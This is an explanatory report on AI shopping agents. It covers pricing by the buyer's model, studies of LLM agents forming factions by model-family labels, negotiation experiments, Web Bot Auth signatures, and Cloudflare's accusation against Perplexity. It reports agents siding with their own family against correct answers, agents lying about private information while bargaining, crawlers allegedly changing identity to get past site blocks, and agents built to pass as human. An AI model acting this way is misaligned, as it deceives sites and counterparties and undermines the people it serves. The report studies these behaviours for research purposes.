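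Suppose half of a shop's visitors use GPT-4o, half use Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all of them choose between two otherwise identical products. Without the sentence, each product gets 50% of the sales. If everyone sees the sentence, the product that carries it gets (95 + 19) / 2 = 57%. If only GPT-4o sees it, that product gets (95 + 50) / 2 = 72.5%. A seller who knows each visitor's model can therefore get 15.5 percentage points more of the sales than one who shows the sentence to everyone, at the same price.

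### Sellers who plan around an agent's mistakes

Complicated fees give sellers another way to profit from what they know about a buyer's agent. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) simulates a market in which two companies sell subscriptions to an AI buyer whose way of comparing offers stays fixed. Each company adds a markup of 0, 4 or 8 a month and chooses one of three ways to describe its fees, none of which changes what the buyer owes. The most complicated description gives some fees per year or per 100 units, so the buyer has to convert them.

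For example, suppose a 12-month contract has a set-up charge of 20, a base fee of 30 a month, 5 a month for extra usage and a monthly credit of 3. The total is 20 + 12 × (30 + 5 − 3) = 404. The highest markup adds 96, which the seller keeps if the buyer still picks its offer.

Ning compared two ways of helping the AI buyer. The buyer picked the best option 84% of the time when given a calculator and 69% of the time when given the correct total for each offer. The test gave equal weight to every combination of markups and descriptions, but real sellers would favour the profitable ones, so the calculator's advantage may not hold in practice.

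Ning therefore looked for patterns of seller behaviour in which neither company could earn more by changing its own choices. In the pattern worst for the buyer, the buyer's average benefit (roughly the value of the service minus its price) was 32.9 units with the calculator and 53.1 with the totals. An agent can make fewer mistakes overall but still make them on the offers that earn sellers the most, though Ning does not claim to have proved that this caused the reversal.

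The reversal is uncertain. When Ning recalculated the result with resampled scenarios, the difference ranged from 13.3 units in the calculator's favour to 33.8 in favour of the totals. The study also does not compare models from different companies. It suggests that a seller would learn little from a model's overall accuracy and would need to know which offers the model gets wrong.

### The arithmetic of charging by model

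Suppose a shop pays €40 for each pair of boots. It has 100 potential customers who use agents running model A and would pay up to €100 a pair, and 100 who use agents running model B and would pay up to €80. Both groups cost the same to serve, so charging them different prices would be price discrimination.

| Prices | Pairs sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| €80 for everyone | 200 | €8,000 |
| €100 for everyone | 100 | €6,000 |
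| €100 for A users, €80 for B users | 200 | €10,000 |

If the shop has to charge everyone the same, €80 is the better price. Separate prices earn it another €2,000, all from A users, who each pay €20 more for the same boots. B users still pay €80, and the shop sells no more boots than before.

The result changes if B users will pay only €60. The shop would earn €4,000 by charging everyone €60 and €6,000 by charging everyone €100, so it would charge €100 and lose the B users. If it charges A users €100 and B users €60, it earns €8,000. A users still pay €100, and 100 more people get boots. B users gain little at €60 because that is the most they will pay, but the shop could charge them €55 and still earn €7,500.

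In this example, if B users' limit is above €70, a single price serves everyone and separate prices only hurt A users. If it is below €70, a single price excludes B users.

### Why the strategy could fail

Setting prices by model can lower the shop's profit if it often misidentifies the model. In the example where B users pay up to €80, an A user mistaken for a B user pays €20 less than the shop intended, and a B user mistaken for an A user sees a price of €100 and leaves. If the shop identifies each buyer correctly with probability *q*, its profit is €4,000 + €6,000 × *q*. At 90% it earns €9,400, but below about 67% it earns less than the €8,000 it would get by charging everyone the same price. The best classifiers can do better than that when they only have to distinguish two models, but they need to watch an agent for some time, and shops usually show prices early in a visit.

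Competing shops limit how much A users will pay. If another shop sells the same boots to everyone for €85, A users whose agents compare prices won't pay €100. The first shop could charge them €84 and B users €80, for a profit of €8,400. This is only €400 more than it would earn from a single price of €80, and charging the two groups different prices could easily cost more than that.

Competition works only if agents compare prices. Almost half of US shoppers already use AI agents to compare grocery prices or find deals, according to *Online grocery pricing for both humans and bots* by the consultancy Bain. Bain expects these agents to split orders between grocers to get the lowest price for each item, and suggests that grocers keep some deals for their physical stores. That would favour human shoppers over all agents, whatever their provider.

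*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a test of eight models by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price when given vague instructions and charged an artificial cost to inspect product details. A seller would have most reason to raise prices for a model that rarely checks other shops.

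A user's instructions can also override a model's usual behaviour. Allouah and colleagues found that telling an agent to prioritise price made it much more sensitive to price. A shop that raised prices for every user of a given model would lose those who had asked for the cheapest option.

A price tuned to one model can also go out of date as soon as the provider updates that model. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's purchases in the mock shop shifted substantially between products, and it went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row.

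Buyers could also get around the higher price. Someone using B could buy boots for €80 and sell them to an A user for €90, leaving both better off. This would be harder with airline tickets, which carry the passenger's name. It would be simpler for the A user to have a second agent buy the boots. A provider that offers several models could also send its customers' purchases through whichever gets the lowest price.

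If customers found out that a shop set separate prices by model, they might stop trusting it, and the provider might punish it. Google can suspend merchants who change their prices at checkout, and Googlebot can add products to a basket to check for this, according to Search Engine Roundtable. Losing access to Google's shoppers could easily cost a shop more than it gained from separate prices.

A shop that can talk to the agent may also have a better guide to what the user will pay. Alavi and Nozari (2026), in *When Agents Shop for You*, had an AI buyer discuss headphones with an AI seller. The buyer received a description of the customer, such as a consultant who travels often, but no budget. Another AI agent then read the conversation and estimated the most that the customer would pay. The researchers had written the descriptions to suggest limits from $50 to $500. The estimates rose by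 almost exactly one dollar for each extra dollar in the intended limit, with an average error of $48.

The estimates were much less informative when the buyer instead had an exact budget and instructions to keep it secret, rising by only 21 cents for each extra dollar of budget. A seller could not tell from the model's name whether the customer is a student or a consultant, so a seller that wants to charge each person as much as possible may care more about the conversation.

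### Charging AI companies for content

AI companies are buyers when their bots pay to read web pages, which publishers can charge for through services from Cloudflare and TollBit. Charging different companies different prices would be easier here than in a shop, because many bots identify their company, a few large companies send much of the traffic, and publishers can use licences to forbid buyers from passing the content on.

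In *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI*, Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah (2026) studied how a publisher might set such prices, using 8,939 articles from the German technology site HardwareLuxx. They assumed that an article was worth $0.004 to a bot for each recorded view by an AI crawler, so an article with 50 views would be worth 20 cents. They then simulated purchases under several pricing systems.

A single price for all articles earned $160 on the articles set aside for testing. Separate prices for the publisher's eight editorial categories earned $189. A system that used a language model to read the articles and group them by likely value earned $264, 65% more than the single price.

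All these gains came from charging different prices for different articles. The purchases were simulated. Every AI company would have paid the same price for the same article, so the study is not evidence of discrimination between providers. Archer and colleagues note that the method could also take the buyer's identity into account if the publisher can observe it.

Real agreements between publishers and AI companies are hard to compare because publishers sometimes accept something other than money, as in Reuters's terms for admitting bots. Two companies could therefore pay a publisher very different sums without one clearly getting a worse deal.

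## How AI agents treat each other when they know the other's model

A buyer's agent may have to negotiate with a shop's agent instead of reading a fixed price off a page. In several experiments from 2025 and 2026, researchers told agents which model they were dealing with and measured whether their behavior changed. Most of these experiments tested cooperation. Bargaining experiments have mainly given agents other facts about the opponent, such as its priorities.

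### Factions among labelled agents

In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a study at Sapienza University of Rome, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) had groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents play two cooperative games. The agents ran on small open-weight models, which anyone can download, from up to five families, each made by a different company: Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and GLM.

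In the first game, Leader Election, the agents have 20 rounds to choose a representative, who needs at least three quarters of the votes. In the second, Exclusion, they vote to remove one another, which takes about two thirds of the votes each time, and the group wins if it shrinks to a set size in time. In every round of both games, each agent votes and sends its vote and a short message to two other agents of its choice. The group wins or loses as a whole, so no agent gains by supporting its own model family.

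The researchers gave some groups of agents no model family names. In other groups, each agent's instructions named its own family and those of its peers. These names were correct in some games and shuffled in others, so a Qwen model might be labeled a GPT agent. They ran each setting 50 times.

The researchers looked for factions by tracking whose votes the agents followed. If agent A sends its vote to agent B in four rounds, and B votes the same way in the round after three of them, the link from A to B has a strength of 0.75. The first measure is the average strength of links between agents with the same label, divided by the average for agents with different labels. In nine-agent Leader Election games with correct labels and equal family sizes, this ratio was 2.46. Pairs that were never in contact count as zero, so the ratio also reflects whom the agents chose to write to.

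For the second measure, a program grouped agents that often agreed with each other into clusters, without using their labels. The researchers then compared the clusters with the labels using adjusted mutual information (AMI), which is about 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they match exactly. They counted a setting as factional only if both measures were clearly above chance.

Factions formed in all 24 settings with family labels and in none of the 12 without. This table gives the range of AMI across group sizes, including groups with equal and unequal families:

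| Labels the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Correct | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
| Shuffled | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |

The result also held when the researchers left out Gemma, and when all the models used the same sampling settings.

### The name and the model behind it

When the researchers shuffled the labels, the agents clustered by the false labels. The same clusters matched the agents' real families poorly, with an AMI of 0.13 or less in ten of the twelve settings. This shows that the name causes the split. If agents had clustered because models of one family write or reason alike, they would still have grouped by real family when the labels were wrong.

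The two exceptions, at 0.18 and 0.29, were groups of nine with families of four, three and two. If the labels in such a group are shuffled so that every agent gets a false one, all the members of one family end up with the same label, so some overlap with the real families was unavoidable.

The models also seem unable to tell when a label is wrong. When the researchers asked them which family they belonged to, they answered correctly 35% of the time without a label, but when given a false label they repeated it 78% of the time. One Qwen model that had been told it was a GPT agent warned others that "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

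When the researchers replaced the family names with meaningless colour labels such as teal and coral, factions still formed in every setting. In Exclusion, the colours often divided the group more sharply than the family names did. So the agents treated peers differently by family, but this doesn't show that they had any opinion of Google's or Alibaba's models.

The design of the games may have encouraged factions. In Leader Election, the agents are told that the leader is the group's only direct channel to humans and are asked who should represent the group, which may make them think of politics. In Exclusion, the agents have almost no grounds for choosing whom to remove, so a shared label is an obvious way to coordinate.

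### What the labels cost

On average, correct labels made the games 30% longer in rounds and increased the text that the agents generated, measured in tokens, by 55%. They also cut the success rate from 96% to 81%. The effect on success varied a lot:

| Game and group size | Success without labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Leader Election, 9 agents | 100% | 96% |
| Leader Election, 12 agents | 99% | 86% |
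| Leader Election, 25 agents | 99% | 84% |
| Exclusion, 9 agents | 100% | 89% |
| Exclusion, 12 agents | 83% | 50% |
| Exclusion, 25 agents | 8% | 0% |

The averages of 96% and 81% leave out the last row, where nearly every group ran out of time. The largest drop, in Exclusion with 12 agents, accounts for much of the difference.

Groups succeed in these games if they reach any decision in time. Del Giudice and colleagues therefore also had groups elect a leader whose answer to a difficult science question would count for everyone. With correct labels, the share of questions that groups got right fell from 82% to 75% for nine agents and from 72% to 64% for twelve. Some groups failed because the answer was wrong, and others because they never elected a leader.

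In one of these games, a Qwen agent had the right answer but voted for another Qwen agent that had a wrong one, reasoning that "Qwen models are usually reliable". It then heard the same wrong answer from two Qwen agents and switched to it. The group elected the agent it had voted for and got the question wrong.

### Agreeing with a wrong majority

*LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) studied this kind of influence in 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Each model first answered multiple-choice questions alone. The researchers then repeated the questions it had answered correctly, while showing it the same wrong answer from seven made-up participants. The conformity rate is the share of these trials in which the model switched to that answer.

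| Label on the wrong majority | Conformity, direct answer | Conformity, step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| The model's own family | 16.4% | 8.1% |
| Another family | 6.9% | 4.7% |
| The model's own colour group | 16.4% | 8.0% |
| The other colour group | 4.2% | 4.8% |

The rise from 13.3% to 16.4% for the model's own family was not statistically significant, although 10 of the 12 models conformed more to their own family. The rise became significant when the researchers excluded Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed far more than the others to begin with, but they chose to exclude it after seeing the results. The fall to 6.9% for another family is a firmer finding because it was significant with all 12 models included.

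The other family in this experiment was always GPT, so conformity could have fallen because of something the models had learnt about GPT specifically. This is less likely because arbitrary colour group labels reduced conformity even more.

Soffer and colleagues also compared AI and human majorities, a separate question from how models treat other companies' models. Conformity rose to 17.4% when the wrong majority was made up of AI assistants. The rate for a human majority was 11.8%, not significantly different from the rate for participants without labels.

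Distrust of another family improved accuracy in this test because the majority was always wrong. It would presumably reduce accuracy if the other family were right. There is some evidence for this in a variation where six participants from the model's own family gave the wrong answer and one GPT participant gave the right one. Conformity was 21.6%, higher than when all seven were wrong. Hearing the correct answer from an outsider seems to have pushed the models further towards their own family's mistake.

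Step-by-step reasoning roughly halved conformity to an unlabelled majority and removed most of the effect of labels. Differences between model families were no longer significant, although an ally from the model's own family still made it less likely to follow a wrong GPT majority. Soffer and colleagues point out that companies often limit reasoning to save money, which would bring back the effect of labels.

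Reasoning may also help less outside this kind of test. The agents at Sapienza could reason before they voted, in one case for more than 17,000 characters, and they still split into factions. Reasoning can't identify the right leader the way it can rule out a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. But factions also formed around the science questions, which the agents could work out for themselves.

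### Larger models and different instructions

Both studies used open-weight models much weaker than the ones most people's agents run on. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested five leading models: Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they measured how considerately each model treated another agent. For example, a model might supervise an agent that was receiving abusive comments, or work alongside one struggling with a proof. Each model saw a label identifying the other agent's model.

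Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more considerate towards their own model families than towards others, while Grok 4.3 was less considerate towards its own. Averaged across the settings, a model's rate of considerate behaviour differed by at most 13 percentage points between its own family and other families. Within a single setting, one model's rate varied by up to 75 points depending on the recipient. Gemini received the best treatment overall and Grok the worst.

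Unequal treatment by model family is therefore not limited to small open-weight models. But this comparison changed both the other agent's model and its label, so unlike the test with shuffled labels, it can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the agent's behaviour. Comforting an agent is also very different from giving it a discount. The setting closest to a conflict of interest was a shared queue for computing time, where the other agent could get nothing done unless the model gave up some of its own jobs. Grok 4.3 did so most often, despite scoring second lowest overall.

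The effect of a name can also depend on small differences in the instructions. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had pairs of models play 20 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each player receives 10 points and decides how many to keep and how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by 1.6 and splits it equally. Each point contributed returns 0.8 points to each player, so the contributor loses 0.2 points but the pair gains 0.6.

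Long and Teplica told some models that they were playing "another AI agent" and told others, falsely, that they were playing themselves. GPT-4o was instructed to put collective welfare first in some games and its own payoff first in others. When told it was playing itself, it contributed about two points less per round under the collective instructions and between one and three points more under the selfish ones. Long and Teplica then reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the rules or asking for reasons. GPT-4o's differences all shrank to less than one point, and most of those in the selfish games changed direction.

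Changing an agent's instructions could thus probably do a lot to make it favour its own family, or to stop it from doing so. For the same reason, the percentages from any one of these experiments may not carry over to a commercial agent with different instructions.

### Recognising a model from its writing

In a real negotiation, an agent may not be told which model it is dealing with, and would then have to recognise the model from its messages. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this, using models from the GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral families. One model responded to a prompt, such as a maths problem or a request for a summary, and another read the response and chose the family it came from.

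The models were much better at identifying their own family's answers than those of other families, and many recognised their own family's answers more than 90% of the time. This figure may overstate their ability, because a model that always named its own family would score 100%. With five equally common families, such a model would have an F1 score of 0.33 for its own family, and the GPT models scored only 0.37 on the maths problems. Some of the apparent self-recognition could therefore come from a tendency to name their own family.

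Models were weak at recognising other families, and GPT was the easiest to spot. They were right 33.8% of the time when the other model came out before their training data ended, and 14.9% of the time when it came out later. Guessing among five families would give 20%. An agent would probably fail to identify a newly released model, as would the classifiers that websites could use to identify visitors.

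The study tested models that have long been superseded, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. Models with stronger reasoning were slightly better at identifying other model families, so today's models may do better. A counterparty could also train a separate program to recognise writing styles rather than rely on its agent's judgement.

Choi and colleagues also tested what models do when they know their partner's name. In one experiment, a model wrote guidance to help another solve maths problems. When the helper knew its partner's name, the accuracy of some weaker partners improved by up to 10%, apparently because the helper gave them more structured explanations. Strong partners gained almost nothing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's help was equally good whether or not it knew the name.

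In another experiment, models wrote answers for a judge to compare, and most won more often when they knew which model was judging. A seller's agent could use the same ability to tailor its pitch to a buyer's model, although the judges in this experiment were choosing between answers, not making purchases. Choi and colleagues also tested whether knowing a model's identity made its safety rules easier to get around, and found no significant overall effect.

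### From knowing to bargaining

An agent may know a great deal about its opponent and still fail to use that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated over a car. The contract had ten terms, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. Each agent had private weights for these terms, so a good negotiator would give way on terms that mattered little to it and ask for something valuable in return.

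Some agents also received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. Such a list is far more useful than a model's name, which doesn't show what a particular customer wants. Both agents ran on Qwen3-235B, and the researchers repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In the table, a score of 0 means the result was no better for the agent than walking away, and 1 means the agent got its ideal contract.

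| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Negotiations without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Only the buyer | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Only the seller | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

Informing only the seller helped the buyer. The seller's score fell, though the drop could be due to chance, and more negotiations failed. The agents' written reasoning shows that they understood the information, since they identified the other side's priorities early and mostly correctly. But sellers tended to use this information to please the buyer. When a seller gave up its preferred car model or interior, the final price was almost the same as when the buyer conceded.

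The final price depended far more on the first price either side proposed than on how much the agents cared about price. The researchers also had the agents state, before each offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. This did not make the contracts more efficient, and informed agents failed to reach a deal more often, in 20% of negotiations instead of 13%.

*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found something similar with models from several families. Agents with private information lied about it systematically, and their opponents were somewhat gullible. The lies didn't get the informed agents a better price, because those agents also made softer opening offers and conceded more.

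Not all newer models share this weakness. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much agents knew about each other in simulated trade, bargaining and auctions. In trade, full information raised the gains of Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.3 and GPT-6 Luna but lowered those of GPT-6 Sol. In bargaining, it led Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 to propose more balanced offers, but their outcomes were much less balanced.

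*How Behavioral Structure Shapes Agent Strategy in Language-Based Economic Games* (2026) comes closer to the question of identity, because its agents had profiles of different kinds of opponent. Agents with more detailed knowledge of how an opponent behaves chose different strategies in bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games. The estimated effect on results was generally positive in bargaining and negotiation, but changing strategy did not always help.

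None of these experiments, and apparently no other published study, told a negotiator which model it faced and then measured the price. A good test would copy the method from Sapienza by having sellers' agents bargain with the same buyer's agent under its real name, a false name, a colour and no name. If the price followed the name even when it was false, the sellers' agents would be reacting to the label. If the price changed only with the buyer's real model, the cause would be how that model bargains.

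Until someone runs such a test, it seems unlikely that most agents would get a much better price just from learning the other's model, because they struggle to profit even from more useful information. But a company could work out the strategy for its agent. It could test the models buyers commonly use, find out which opening price or concession works best against each, and write the results into its agent's instructions. It could also have ordinary software set the price and use the agent only to gather information, much as a separate AI agent in Alavi and Nozari's study estimated customers' budgets from a conversation.

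### Hiding labels from the agents

Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding each agent's model from the other agents in a group and showing them only what they need to know about each other's abilities. An orchestrator, the program that coordinates the group, would keep a record of the models so that it could assign tasks, trace errors and hold the right provider responsible.

Hiding the labels that identify each agent's model takes little effort, and it worked in every game tested. It probably works because models are poor at recognising one another from text. It also removes a way to manipulate the group, because agents cannot check a label they read in a message. In experiments by Soffer and colleagues, wrong answers became more persuasive when an unverified label described the participants as "safety-audited" or "safety-aligned". Conformity rose from 13.3% to 19.6% even when the model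 had read nothing about its own status.

Hiding names means losing the tailored help that Choi and colleagues found useful for weaker models. A description of each agent's abilities might preserve much of this benefit, but Del Giudice and colleagues did not test one. Such descriptions could also become labels. If five agents in a group are tagged "strong at maths", they may form a faction as the teal agents did, so it would be safer to describe each agent individually.

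Agents can also have good reason to care which model a peer uses. Two agents on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between different models. An agent that can't see model names can't allow for this, but the orchestrator can when it counts the votes. Soffer and colleagues also suggest having every agent commit to an answer before it sees anyone else's, which keeps the first answer independent whether or not model names are visible.

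The proposal suits a company that runs a team of agents and controls every message between them. A shopper's agent and a shop's agent usually have no common orchestrator, and either can tell the other which model it runs on. A marketplace could act as one by passing messages between them and withholding the models' names. Both sides would have to trust it with those names, which would be difficult if the marketplace also had its own shopping agent.

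## Signed identities for agents and the reasons to hide

A company that runs a team of agents can decide which names the agents see. When an agent visits someone else's website, its provider can decide only what to disclose, and the site may work out more. Web Bot Auth gives providers a proof of identity that, unlike a user-agent string, outsiders can't forge. It also doesn't depend on network addresses, which cloud companies share among customers and reassign. Whether a provider gains by using it depends on how sites treat agents that identify themselves this way.

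### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth relies on a pair of keys, which are long numbers. The private key makes signatures. The public key can check them but can't make them. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the draft standard. If someone asks ChatGPT's cloud browser to find waterproof boots, it works like this:

1. OpenAI has already created a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a file at a fixed address on chatgpt.com.
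2. The browser prepares a request for the shop's page. It lists the parts of the request that it will sign, such as the shop's domain, adds a start and an expiry time, and computes a signature with the private key.
3. The browser sends the request with three extra headers. Signature-Agent gives the address chatgpt.com, Signature-Input lists the signed parts and the times, and Signature contains the signature itself.
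4. The shop, or a security company that filters its traffic, fetches the public key from chatgpt.com or uses a stored copy. It checks that the signature fits the request and has not expired.
5. The shop decides whether to admit the visitor.

If anyone changes a signed part of the request on the way, the check fails. In the request Willison captured, the signature covered the site's domain, the page's path, the type of request and the address chatgpt.com, and it was valid for an hour. Anyone who intercepted the request could have resent it within that hour, but only for the same page. A signature that covers only the domain would work for any page on the site until it expires.

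Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Web Bot Auth* that the draft recommends a 24-hour limit, while Cloudflare suggests about a minute. An agent can also include a random number in each signature, which lets a site refuse any signature it has already seen. If a thief obtains the private key, the provider can remove the matching public key from its file, but sites with a stored copy will keep accepting the thief's signatures until they refresh it.

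### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a request came from someone who holds the private key matching a public key at the stated address. OpenAI controls chatgpt.com, so a shop can attribute a request signed with a key published there to OpenAI. If the shop doesn't know who runs a domain, the signature shows only that the request came from the same party as earlier requests signed with that key. A fraudster can also register a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly.

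The signature doesn't identify the model or the user, and Meunier and Major forbid providers from tying a key to a particular person. It also doesn't show what the user intends. Someone who wants to buy boots and someone who wants to test stolen card numbers could send equally valid signatures through the same agent.

These limits are partly deliberate. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the method. Its charter, on the page *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes identifying users, defining a vocabulary for bots' intentions and tracking bots' reputations. It also excludes direct interfaces between agents, so two agents that negotiate by message would need another way to prove their identities.

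Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, objects that knowing who is visiting does not tell a site whether to let them in. Cloudflare has made a similar point: "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." A signature still helps a site decide, because the site can record how requests from chatgpt.com behave over time and set its rules accordingly, though that record describes OpenAI's users as a group.

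A request can carry more than one signature. If a small company's shopping agent uses a rented browser, both the company and the browser service can sign, so the shop can see both names. This would help because many current signatures identify only the browser service. However, the browser service's signature shows only that it forwarded a request signed by the agent, not that either company authorised the other to act for it.

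At an IETF meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland pointed out that anyone can publish somebody else's public key at their own address, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The August 2026 draft partly addresses this by requiring sites to check the key and the address together. If a site knows a key from chatgpt.com, it must not attribute a request to a different address just because the same key verifies it.

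### Who signs and who checks

By late 2026, several large companies sign at least some of their agents' requests:

| Company | What it signs | How much |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Every request |
| Google | Google-Agent | Some requests, as an experiment |
| Meta | Muse and a search crawler | A small number of requests |
| Amazon's cloud business | A browser it rents to developers of agents | Requests from developers who turn signing on |

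OpenAI began signing requests on 25 July 2025, according to DataDome's *Detecting and Authenticating ChatGPT Agent* (2025). Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* lists agent.bot.goog as the address its signed requests use. Google advises sites to keep checking network addresses by default and treat signatures as an extra. Amazon's *BrowserSigningConfigInput* page shows that signing is an on-off setting, so two agents using the same rented browser could look very different to a shop.

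Meta started signing requests from its Muse agent around 12 October 2026, without an announcement. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Jérôme Segura of DataDome, a bot-detection company, noticed the signatures in the company's traffic. Amazon had blocked Muse three weeks earlier, partly because Muse did not identify itself, but there is no evidence that the block caused the change. If Meta signs all of Muse's requests, it will be easier for Amazon to either admit or block the agent.

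Most shops will leave signature checks to a security or hosting company. OpenAI lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as companies that verify its signatures automatically. Sites hosted by Vercel can let the agent in without further settings, while customers of the other three may have to add a rule. Akamai calls the agent "ChatGPT Agent", but it appears in one of Cloudflare's menus as "dots, OpenAI", after OpenAI's personal agent. A shop owner who looks for the wrong name could easily leave the agent blocked.

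Amazon's shop refuses outside AI agents, but its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), helps other companies admit them. In November 2025, AWS announced that its web firewall now admits agents with verified signatures by default (AWS, 2025). The firewall previously blocked unverified agents in its AI category. AWS also advertises signing as a way for agents to face fewer CAPTCHAs, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Browser now reduces CAPTCHAs with Web Bot Auth (Preview)* (2025).

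Agents disclosed much less in 2025. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 prominent agents by Leon Staufer and colleagues, found that most did not tell users or third parties by default that they were AI. Some were designed to pass for human visitors. The survey relied on public documents and correspondence with developers, so it measured what companies documented more than what their agents did on websites. It also came before Google's and Meta's experiments with signing.

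The standard is still unfinished. The working group's charter set April 2026 as the target for sending a specification to the IETF's leadership for approval, but the history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026) shows that the group only adopted the protocol as its own draft on 1 September.

### Lists of approved agents

Any site can check a signature without having dealt with the signer before, but in practice many sites will use a list that somebody else keeps. An agent on Cloudflare's list of signed agents must also follow Cloudflare's policy. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* names OpenAI as the operator and notes that end users can control what the agent does.

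Cloudflare lists a company's agent only if the company applies and reaches a minimum amount of traffic, and it removes the agent if the traffic stops. The website Agent Community calls this system both quality control and gatekeeping. A new provider could sign every request correctly and still be treated as an unknown bot. It might also struggle to reach the minimum if sites refuse it because it is not on the list. Large providers don't have this problem, so the rule can favour them even though it names no company.

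The browser service Browserbase compares its signatures to a passport, which is more useful the more places accept it. A small company can avoid the minimum by using a listed browser service, but a shop may then judge the company by how the service's other customers behave.

According to Rijo, Visa and Mastercard worked with Cloudflare in October 2025 to build their schemes for agents' purchases, the Trusted Agent Protocol and Agent Pay, on the same Web Bot Auth signatures. Card networks need to know who initiated a purchase when a customer disputes it, so a signature is useful to them.

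Payment can also make identification unnecessary, because a publisher that only wants its fee doesn't need to know which company is paying. In August 2026, Cloudflare announced wallets that let agents pay for what they access, and it made identity optional (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access*).

### Silence, a browser's name and a false name

Most requests on the web carry no signature, so a missing one is not evidence that an agent's provider is deceiving anyone. Meunier and Major write that a site which sees no signature has learned nothing about the sender, including whether it is automated. The site may still turn unsigned visitors away.

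A generic browser name is harder to judge. An agent that uses Chromium, the open-source software behind Chrome, may need to send a Chrome user-agent string for pages to display properly. ChatGPT's agent sends such a string with a signature, so any site that checks signatures can recognise it. The string is more misleading when the agent sends no other identification and its provider knows that the site requires agents to declare themselves. This was the case when Perplexity declined to give Comet's Assistant a name that Amazon could recognise.

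An agent that falsely uses another company's name, such as a scraper that calls itself Googlebot to get past a block, deceives the site and may damage that company's reputation. Signatures can stop this, but only if the site requires them, because otherwise an impostor can leave out the signature and just give the name.

False names also have honest uses. Lane discovered Time's separate pages by sending requests under the names of other companies' bots, which he could not have done if Time's servers had required valid signatures. As signing spreads, outsiders will find it harder to check whether a site treats companies differently. They will need the companies' help or have to ask each company's real agent to open the page.

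### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (4 August 2025), Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers. Cloudflare said the crawlers first visited sites under Perplexity's declared name, then changed their user-agent string and networks when a site blocked them. It also said they ignored robots.txt or did not fetch it.

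Cloudflare tested Perplexity by setting up new websites that barred all bots and then asking it questions about them. Perplexity gave detailed answers, and some visits to the sites came from what looked like an ordinary Chrome browser on a Mac. ChatGPT stopped when it met the same kind of block. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the undeclared crawler for its customers.

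Perplexity replied that Cloudflare's analysis contained technical errors. TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools* reports a mix-up over a third-party service that Perplexity used. In a blog post quoted in Slashdot's *Perplexity Says Cloudflare's Accusations of 'Stealth' AI Scraping Are Based On Embarrassing*, Perplexity called such errors "disqualifying" and said that a company unable to tell an assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide what counts as legitimate traffic. Contrary Research's *Debating the Open Internet* (2025) also quotes Perplexity's argument that its agents fetch a page only when a person asks a question that needs it. Montti, a search marketing writer, found Perplexity's case against Cloudflare's blocking strong.

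Many companies may use the same third-party service, so Cloudflare's estimate of how much disguised traffic came from Perplexity could be too high. This objection is weaker against Cloudflare's test, because hardly anyone else had a reason to visit brand-new websites just after Cloudflare had asked Perplexity about them. Whoever made the visits was probably working for Perplexity, directly or under contract.

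Perplexity's argument about real users supports letting its fetcher in, and it is fair to ask whether sites should treat a fetcher like a crawler. But a fetcher that acts for a real person can still give its name, so the argument does not justify using a browser's name to get in after a site has refused it.

Cloudflare sells tools for blocking bots and charging them, so it benefits when people worry about hidden crawlers. Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity concerns software that reads pages to answer questions, so it is not evidence about how Perplexity's shopping agent behaves. Signatures would have settled only part of the dispute. If Perplexity had signed its declared requests, Cloudflare could have proved that those were genuine, but the missing signatures on the other requests would not have proved who sent them.

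### When hiding pays

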